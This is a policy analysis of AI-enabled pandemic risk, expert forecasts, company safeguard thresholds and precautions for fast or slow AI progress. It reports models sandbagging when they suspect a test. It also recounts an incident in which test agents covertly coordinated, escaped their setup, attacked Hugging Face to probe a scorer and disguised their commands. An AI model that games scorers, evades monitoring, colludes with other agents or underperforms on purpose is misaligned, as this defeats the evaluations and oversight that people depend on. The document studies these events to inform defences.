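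These results matter mainly because of who can use the skill. If a general model can do what used to need a specialised tool, restricting that tool protects less, and someone who can't operate it can ask the model for the same results in ordinary language. The line between helping novices and helping experts then depends less on the type of software and more on whether the user can tell a good design from a bad one.

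Designing a pathogen is a far harder problem. A binding protein has one function, which a laboratory can check with a simple test. The parts of a virus have to work together inside a living body, withstand its defences and spread to other people. A binding test measures none of these abilities, and a change that improves one can ruin another. Even among the new binding proteins that specialised models picked as most promising, roughly nine in ten failed. According to Transformer, experts doubted in early 2026 that even the world's best virologists could design a highly contagious and lethal pathogen to order. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies such risks, said he wasn't sure how far away that ability was and found the uncertainty very worrying.

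Protein design is therefore evidence about the direction of AI progress, but it reveals very little about present danger. It fits a gradual path because general models first answered questions about biology, then operated specialists' tools, and now do some of the specialists' work, with each stage visible before the next.

### Where companies draw their lines

AI companies use tests like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a lower threshold for helping people make known kinds of weapon and a higher one for new kinds. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people.

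In the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that aren't novel. In November, the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large improvement in advance.

OpenAI's ratings have followed a similar course. In December 2025 the company described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity at launch, but that rating has no bearing on biology, which OpenAI assesses separately, because finding software flaws is very different from making a pathogen. The protein results alone wouldn't meet the biological definition of Critical, since they involve no threat and needed many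 people working in a laboratory.

A rating above the lower threshold is best read as a company's judgement that it can no longer rule the danger out, so it does not contradict the laboratory trial. The trial tested whether mid-2025 models made a detectable difference to novices. A company usually has to decide within weeks, and without a trial, whether a stronger model might do so, which gives it good reason to act before it has proof. In early 2026, Anthropic said that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". It added that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and what they would need, partly because governments keep such information secret.

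When AI did worse than experts on written tests, a company could reasonably say that its model wasn't much use to someone trying to make a biological weapon. METR notes that this argument no longer works, because AI now beats the experts on most of the tests. However, a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

The ratings also describe what a model can do before safeguards, while most users get a version that refuses some dangerous requests, though far from all. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, after its limited release, refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and properly answered 99% of harmless ones. The best systems refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

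### When a model suspects a test

All these ratings assume that a model shows its full ability when tested. That assumption is becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that suspects a test might perform worse than it could, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on Apollo Research's arithmetic tests. It might also be more careful to refuse dangerous requests than it would be in ordinary use, making its safeguards look stronger than they are.

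The problem casts doubt on low scores and refusals more than on high scores. A model can't fake knowledge it lacks, so a score above that of every human expert is still informative. A judgement that a model has reached a threshold is therefore more reliable than a judgement that it hasn't, and the most important current judgement about Mythos 5.2 is that it hasn't reached one.

Evaluators can reduce the problem but not remove it. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, which removes one reason for a low score, but a model could still do badly on purpose. Long trials with real people offer a better check, because a model hiding its ability would have to give subtly worse help through thousands of ordinary conversations. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, mostly about the practical problem in front of them.

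Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. According to METR, this one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading written biology tests cost. Companies launched four new leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory. The organiser recommends running a trial about every six months and checking the quicker tests against it.

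## How likely and how deadly is an AI-enabled pandemic?

Public discussion of AI and biological weapons often merges three outcomes: an attack, a pandemic that kills millions, and human extinction. Biological attacks have happened, though rarely. As far as anyone knows, nobody has started a deadly pandemic on purpose, and nobody knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. We can often learn little about one of these outcomes from evidence about another.

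### Why have biological attacks been so rare?

Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Nobody died from the salmonella attack meant to sway a local election, the release of crop-damaging flies in California or the two attempts to send ricin by post. None of these attacks could have started a pandemic, because anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person and salmonella seldom does.

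Money hasn't been enough to make a biological attack deadly either. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later released nerve agent in Tokyo, spent about $60 million (inflation-adjusted) on weapons of mass destruction, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). The cult released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but harmed no one.

Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera in interviews that biological weapons are hard to make and bad as weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side first would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

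Few people have the skill, and very few of those want to commit mass murder. Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many including private companies. Michael Montague estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one late step is and whether colleagues would notice secret work at night. Kevin Esvelt's estimate is closer to Sharkey's. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody at the time knew of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released.

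### Which of these barriers does AI lower?

AI mostly lowers the barriers of knowledge and planning. Olvera accepts that AI can explain difficult research, reduce the expertise needed to modify a virus's genome, and help people organise a complicated project. The protection that remains depends partly on how much practical skill matters. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think other experts overrate its importance, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. However, Olvera's interviewees would have predicted that he would choose a bomb over a biological weapon.

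Olvera argues that AI hasn't yet changed that choice much, because it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier and can't make a virus easier to aim. This is convincing for most attackers, who have ordinary aims, such as a government that wants territory or a group that wants concessions. It is much less convincing for the rare attacker who wants as many people as possible to die, because uncontrolled spread is no drawback to that person. Lack of skill, equipment and time to work unobserved stops such attackers, but AI is already eroding the skill barrier. Olvera adds that automated laboratories could reduce the need for skill further, and that economic upheaval could produce more people with a grudge.

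### What do experts think the odds are?

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presented what was then the largest survey of experts on this question. The institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median answer was 0.3%.

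The participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a new level of ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the specialists' median rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by the time the survey appeared, years earlier than most of the panel expected.

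The specialists thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

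A later survey suggests that 1.5% is not the experts' current estimate, even though AI has passed the virology test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although the survey came after o3's result and its question was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have thought that a written test mattered less than the first panel had assumed.

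Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning that the trial had found no significant benefit from AI. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The virologists had made the worst predictions of the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 30% of the novices without AI would complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' median was 8%, and the actual result was 6.6%. Virologists may therefore overestimate how easily beginners learn this work, although the groups were small.

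Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, estimated the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people would cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He combined separate estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. His central estimate is 0.15% a year without much help from AI. It rises to 1.0% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The novice trial found no effect close to that size on its simpler tasks, though it used mid-2025 models.

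In a January 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Richard Moulange gave a higher figure, a 1% to 2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026, and expected it to rise significantly in later years. That range includes the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5%, but the institute's figure covers every epidemic that people cause, with or without AI. Only the 1.2 percentage points above the baseline reflect AI's contribution.

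| Source | Event | Central estimate | If AI provides much more help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, specialists | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all respondents | The same, or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, later 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by an individual or tiny group, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
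| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Moulange | AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 | 1–2% | not given |

The assumption behind the last column differs by row. For Parry and colleagues, it is that, in a repeat of the novice trial, 25% of people would succeed with AI and 5% without it.

### How much weight can these numbers bear?

The estimates look more consistent than the opinions behind them. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Righetti's 90% range for his higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. The sources also overlap. Righetti co-wrote the institute's full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and the institute helped him run his own review. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between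 independent sources would be.

The past 45 years without a deliberately caused epidemic are too short a record to show whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%. If the risk had been 0.3% throughout, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would have been 0.997^45, or about 87%. At 1.5%, it would have been about 51%. The record does count against much higher figures, since a 5% annual risk would have left only a 10% chance of no epidemic. Another ten years without one would add little evidence, because the probability of that is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

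Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey counted accidental releases as well as attacks. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release, and AI that helps terrorists would not change the risk of another such accident. In a 2005 survey that he cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine bombs in that period, so such an attack arguably occurred, but not the kind of catastrophe that the question brings to mind.

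Estimates this uncertain can still guide a decision if the stakes are high enough. The institute's specialists thought safeguards could cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%, which would save at least 850 lives a year on average. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, which would raise the average to about 21,000 a year. These estimates are good enough to justify spending a lot of money on reducing the risk, but far too rough to determine whether it doubled between 2025 and 2026.

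### Can a virus be both very lethal and very contagious?

Smith's scenario, in which AI designs a virus that destroys humanity, needs a pathogen that spreads widely and kills most of the people it infects. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes a reply by Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses by computer and develops AI for protein design. Wilke accepts that someone might one day do harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people, but he is "quite confident" that an attack that killed millions is not a worry for at least a few decades.

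Wilke's first argument is that lethality and contagiousness generally trade off. Seasonal H3N2 flu infects the upper airways, so it passes easily between people and is usually mild. H5N1 bird flu infects cells deep in the lungs, so it causes much worse disease but spreads poorly between people. Wilke therefore thinks the virus that kills the most people overall is much less lethal than most of us imagine. In his view, COVID came close to the worst case because it was severe enough to kill millions but mild enough that many people ignored it and went on infecting others.

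Esvelt replied in Asterisk that COVID killed less than 1% of those infected, and that a virus could be 10, 20 or 50 times as lethal. Natural selection might eventually favour milder strains, but he says this would happen too slowly to help us. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the fleas that carried the Black Death left a victim's body and infected other people, so killing the victim helped the disease spread. Smallpox is an even clearer exception to the trade-off, since it killed roughly three in ten of those it infected and still spread around the world for centuries.

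The trade-off is therefore a tendency with exceptions, and Wilke says only that it holds "in general". But a natural exception doesn't show that anyone could design another. Whether anyone could depends on Wilke's second argument, that nobody has done the basic science needed to combine one virus's lethality with another's contagiousness, and that AI can't work out how without long and expensive experiments.

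The best evidence on AI's ability to design viruses comes from Evo, a model trained on genomes. Zimmer (2026), writing in the New York Times, reports that scientists made viruses from its designs and 16 worked. All were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus the scientists had based the work on. Moulange considers this a huge step because AI had improved on nature, and he rejects the common saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who wasn't involved in the study, told Zimmer that the new viruses were very similar to natural species and relied on the same biology.

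Both describe the same result fairly. AI can now improve on a natural virus in one narrow respect, if it has trained on thousands of examples from that virus's family and scientists can test many designs in a dish. Dish experiments can't measure how a virus would spread between people, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) treats designing anything that replicates as much harder than designing a protein. This strongly supports Wilke's claim that experiments are the bottleneck, but it is weaker support for his "few decades" timeframe, since a government or a well-funded group could run experiments, and specialists have underestimated AI's progress in virology before.

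Wilke's comparison with COVID is also less reassuring than he intends, because an engineered virus no more damaging than COVID could still kill many millions of people. His argument does make the collapse of civilisation unlikely. To kill 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, a virus that infected half the world would have to kill 30% of those infected, which is more than thirty times COVID's rate. People would also react to such a disease far more strongly than they did to COVID, and by isolating themselves they would reduce the share infected.

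The death toll would depend on both the virus and the response. A former senior official at the US health department told Axios that AI and advances in biology give the country a better chance of responding to a pandemic than it had in 2020 (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026).

### Could a pathogen kill everyone?

Human extinction would be much harder to cause than even the worst pandemic in history. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician looked for ways AI could cause it through nuclear war, climate change or pathogens. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether one would try. They started with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat.

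The team judged that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but considered a pandemic a plausible route to extinction. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought near-total lethality was probably achievable in principle. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach every one of them.

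Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions, and would fail if it missed any of them:

- It would have to adopt human extinction as a goal.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep running without human support, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society collapsed.

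The fourth condition matters most for the interim period, when AI will still depend on people. An AI system that needs people can help a murderer start a pandemic, but it can't kill off the survivors. By RAND's analysis, extinction is mainly a danger from AI far more capable and independent than today's, but less advanced AI could help cause a pandemic that kills millions. The conditions describe what is possible without estimating its probability. Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers.

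80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites researchers who put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next hundred years at more than 1 in 10,000 and possibly as high as 1 in 100. Spread evenly over the century, the higher figure is about 0.01% a year, a thirtieth of the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The extinction estimate rests on even less evidence than that baseline.

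These figures could change as biology advances. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* compares the present with 1900, when nuclear winter was not a risk because nobody knew how to build nuclear weapons. It predicts that a slow takeoff would bring dangerous biological knowledge before the means to protect against it.

Mirror life is the main example of a biological danger that doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Moulange regards it as an extinction-level concern because human immune systems might fail to recognise it.

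Current estimates put mirror organisms at least ten years away. George Church and other leading biologists worry that AI could shorten that to less than ten. Wiblin suggested to Moulange that only a state programme would be close enough to success for AI's help to matter, because building a mirror organism is among the hardest projects in biology. A government, or a research project that succeeds before anyone has decided whether mirror organisms should be built, is therefore a likelier source than a malicious amateur with a chatbot.

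## How do the precautions differ between a gradual and a sudden path?

On a gradual path, people can respond to what weaker AI systems do, including the harm they cause, while on a sudden path they have only the protections they prepared beforehand. Some precautions, such as a stock of good masks, help either way, but others, such as a law written after the first serious accident, depend on having time to respond.

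### Is a gradual path safer?

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff provides time when it is most useful, while AI systems are powerful but still manageable. Researchers can then experiment on these systems instead of only theorising about them. Lawmakers, who tend to act on problems they can see, have time to respond. Developers can also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, but only if the next one isn't too much more capable.

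Altman also thought short timelines would make a slow takeoff more likely. If powerful AI came early, there would be fewer spare chips for a new system to use all at once. Companies would also find it easier to coordinate, because only a few, nearly all Western, could build leading systems.

Part of the case for hurrying to get a slow takeoff now looks weak. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), says the latest gains came mostly from longer training in older data centres, and that companies are about to switch on far more computing power. The best open models now come from China. Companies also can't just choose a takeoff speed, because it depends mostly on how the technology works. Someone can agree that a slow takeoff is safer and still think that hurrying is a poor way to get one.

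A gradual path also has drawbacks. It gives more people time to acquire dangerous abilities, and its warnings help only if somebody acts on them. Repeated incidents without serious harm could teach people to ignore later ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran many copies as separate agents that were not supposed to communicate or use the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra, who helped to investigate the incident independently, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

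The agents were trying to get high scores. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check their methods. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the scorer did not check methods, so the agents gained nothing. Some agents refused to take part. One had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead when another agent told it to.

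OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and staff rebuilt the affected system. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the people in charge didn't know how important the message board was. They restarted the tests, and the agents soon built a new board. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company thinks the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

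Supporters of a gradual path expect events like this. AI far below superintelligence did real but limited damage, and people could study what went wrong. They probably learned more this way than they would have from theory alone. Cotra had expected that a few agents had escaped separately, but she found large teams whose members sometimes sacrificed their own scores to help the group.

### Did anyone learn from it?

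OpenAI changed its practices quickly. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company paused some aspects of training. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It now requires monitoring when it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

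OpenAI also found that the settings it uses for customers can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during such a test. Much of the danger therefore seems to have come from running tests without the usual safeguards, a mistake companies can fix. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI says its response caused significant delays, yet it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

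Politicians also reacted quickly, mostly with proposals. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

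*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify. The chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar the company's agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

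Bills and hearings don't change what a company has to do unless they lead to binding rules. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) finds deep flaws in both the security of leading AI companies and government oversight of them. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across all the major AI companies, but these warnings didn't prevent the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that even on a gradual path, people may not learn from early incidents in time.

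So OpenAI learned a good deal about its own mistakes, but public institutions have learned much less and may not have many more chances to learn. Cotra isn't sure that the world will get another warning this clear, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could hide the problem. In about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, agents had disguised the commands they were running. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same trick could fool people. In August, Cotra expected that within about six months leading agents would be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company.

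If she is right, a gradual path stops giving reliable warnings once AI can hide its failures, which could happen well before superintelligence. The lessons from early incidents are therefore more valuable than they seem at the time.

### Biological defences that work at any speed

AI can give someone advice about making a biological weapon, but that person still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening helps however good the AI's advice was, provided the software recognises the sequence. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

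Many large sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily, but this protects little if other sellers don't. As 2026 began, neither the United States nor the European Union required all sellers to screen. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen, but it didn't cover privately funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced an American bill with the same aim early in 2026. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

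Developers can also restrict who uses specialised biological models, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo's developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms when they trained the model on genomes. These limits will protect less as general models learn to do the same work, which GPT-6 has begun to do with proteins.

If prevention fails, early detection is extremely valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. When infections double every three days, an outbreak noticed two weeks sooner will have infected only about one twenty-fifth as many people. Reading the genetic material in sewage is one way to detect outbreaks early, and it can reveal a virus that nobody had thought to test for.

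Vaccines take longer because even if AI designs them quickly, people still have to manufacture and distribute them, as GovAI's September paper on automated AI research points out. The G7 countries have backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Suppose doctors notice an outbreak when 1,000 people are infected, and infections double every three days. If nothing slowed the disease, it would reach everyone on Earth in about 69 days, a month before a vaccine that met the 100-day goal.

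Protective measures can limit infections before a vaccine is ready. If masks, cleaner indoor air and isolation stretched the doubling time to ten days, only about a million people would have caught the disease by day 100. Detecting the outbreak two weeks earlier as well would cut that to about 40,000. Real epidemics don't grow at such a steady rate, but the example shows why a fast vaccine programme isn't enough by itself.

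Good masks and clean air work against many airborne pathogens, so governments can invest in both without knowing which pathogen is coming or whether AI helped to make it. They would also save lives in a natural pandemic, even if the forecasts about AI turned out to be wrong. A government can add to its stocks as the danger grows if the path is gradual, but has to rely on what it already has if the path is sudden. Masks and clean air would not stop a hostile superintelligence that had other ways to harm people.

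### Why open models weaken company safeguards

A company can enforce its safeguards only while its models stay on computers it controls, so it matters how soon openly released models catch up. GovAI's paper cites a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities used in the July break-in. A safeguard that only the leading companies apply therefore delays wide access to a dangerous ability by a few months.

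How much those months help depends on the defence. In computing, AI can help programmers find and fix many important flaws before open models catch up. In biology, four months is too short to build a vaccine factory or to pass most laws. The leading companies' safeguards still help in biology, but mainly if other defences are already under way.

On a sudden path, the leading company could pull far ahead of its rivals. If a company with a four-month lead began to progress ten times as fast while everyone else kept their present pace, after four months its lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate. The company's safeguards would then cover nearly all of the most dangerous AI, but its rivals would have little power to restrain it. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties.

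Whether to restrict open models is therefore one of the hardest questions to settle without knowing the path. Restrictions make more sense if the main danger is misuse by many people over several years than if it is one company or government gaining unchecked power within months. A compromise would be to restrict only models that fail tests for specific dangers, but developers in every leading country would have to agree to it.

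### Preparing for an explosion in advance

The most detailed proposals for a sudden path come from GovAI's paper. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan of GovAI, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Senior people at competing AI companies rarely ask governments to supervise their own work more closely.

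Chan and his co-authors want governments to prepare early because normal lawmaking would be too slow. They estimate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. In their example, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The example assumes that limits on computing power and data don't slow progress.

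AI could change a great deal between the signing of a law and the date it takes effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates leading AI developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the acceleration in the example had begun on the day of signing, software would be 16 times better and progress would be three times as fast before the law took effect.

Governments would also need to know that an explosion had begun. Companies use their best systems internally before they release them, so there might be no public sign of one. GovAI's paper finds that existing reporting rules, including those in California and New York, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. It recommends that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among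 staff, experiments and AI labour. With the spending figures, economists could estimate the returns to software research much more accurately. Independent auditors could also work inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

Other proposals would give governments ways to intervene, such as safety conditions that a company must meet before it continues and what GovAI calls a "speed limit" on how quickly AI's abilities may grow. Governments could also prepare to pause particular research in data centres. They could require companies to run some tests on computers with no outside connection, a measure that the July break-in strongly supports.

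The paper also recommends emergency plans for AI-enabled attacks, loss of control over AI, mass unemployment and international crises, and war games to practise for an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some agreements, such as promises to share power after AI surpasses people, are possible only beforehand, because once one side is clearly winning, it has little reason to promise anything.

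Reporting and emergency plans are the easiest of these measures to justify, because they cost relatively little and would still be useful if no explosion came. A speed limit is more difficult because it requires a reliable measure of AI's abilities, and many of the tests are already too easy for the best models. Chan and his co-authors also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing down every company except its favourite.

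### Would slowing down help?

People in the industry call deliberate slowing "pacing". In a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Altman seemed to agree, saying after the break-in, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

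In November, Smith said he doubted that pacing would help much if progress became explosive, which fits his view that the greatest near-term danger is terrorists with AI. Slowing the next generation of AI does not affect models people have already downloaded. It also lengthens the interim period, which makes people safer only if they use the extra time to build defences.

In August, *The Pacing of the Frontier* collected supporters' arguments for pacing. Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says most of the signatories he knows want to slow down temporarily, to a rate still much faster than today's. Hammond wants artificial "buffers" between jumps in ability. Until now, human researchers have needed months to produce each new model, which has given everyone else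 time to test the last one and adapt to it. He expects that once AI does all the research, an advance that used to take three to six months will take at most a day.

There is little evidence for Hammond's forecast, which is far higher than the tenfold acceleration in Chan's example. But even Chan's example shows why slowing down during an explosion differs from pausing before it. Suppose a speed limit holds progress to twice today's pace.

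| Policy | Time for nine doublings | Time for the last five |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 17 months | 4.7 months |
| Six-month pause at the start, then no limit | 23 months | 4.7 months |
| Speed limit at twice today's pace | 24 months | 11.3 months |

The pause and the speed limit delay the end point by about the same amount. But the speed limit more than doubles the time available while AI is most powerful, when testing matters most, and the pause adds no time to that period. This is a good argument against the claim that pacing can't help with explosive progress.

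By the same figures, a project that secretly ignored the speed limit could complete the last five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, in less than five months. Inspectors would have to notice the violation and stop it within that time, possibly in another country. The limit would therefore achieve little without the monitoring and verification that Chan and his co-authors propose, and nobody has yet shown that such verification would work between rival powers.

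Some people think companies should stop without waiting for an agreement. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that continuing has become so dangerous that stopping is rational even for one company alone, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the others to stop. He therefore doesn't think the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would do better by continuing no matter what the others did. In August, Mowshowitz didn't think continuing was that dangerous yet, but he was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

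Irving's argument works only if the leaders of AI companies believe the danger is that great. Leaders who think the danger is smaller, or who expect a rival to be more reckless, will still see a reason to continue. The case for preparing to slow down is much stronger, because people can prepare without agreeing now on when to slow down.

### Choosing without knowing the path

Governments have to spend money before they know which path AI will take. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy for doing so. RAND doesn't know how close the danger is, whether countries can agree to restrain AI, or whether one country could gain a decisive lead, so it recommends that the United States spend money now to keep several strategies possible, from joint development with China to a verified global halt. Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and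 nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

Most of the measures above can be taken without assuming one path, and they differ mainly in how early the work has to start. Keeping options open still has drawbacks, and some options conflict, as with open models.

| Measure | On a gradual path | On a sudden path | Worth taking under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Blocks some attacks for years | Helps if already in force | Yes |
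| Disease detection, vaccines and protective equipment | Can grow with the danger | Help only if ready beforehand | Yes, starting now |
| Safeguards at leading companies | Delay wide access by a few months | Cover more of the most dangerous AI | Yes |
| Independent investigation of incidents | Many chances to learn | Few chances, perhaps none | Yes |
| Reporting on automated AI research | Shows whether progress is speeding up | May give the only warning | Yes |
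| Emergency plans | People can revise them after each crisis | People must have them in advance | Yes |
| Speed limit on AI progress | Rarely needed | Valuable if inspectors can enforce it | Prepare it, but use it only if progress accelerates sharply |
| Restricting open models | Reduces misuse | Could help one group gain unchecked power | Depends on the path |
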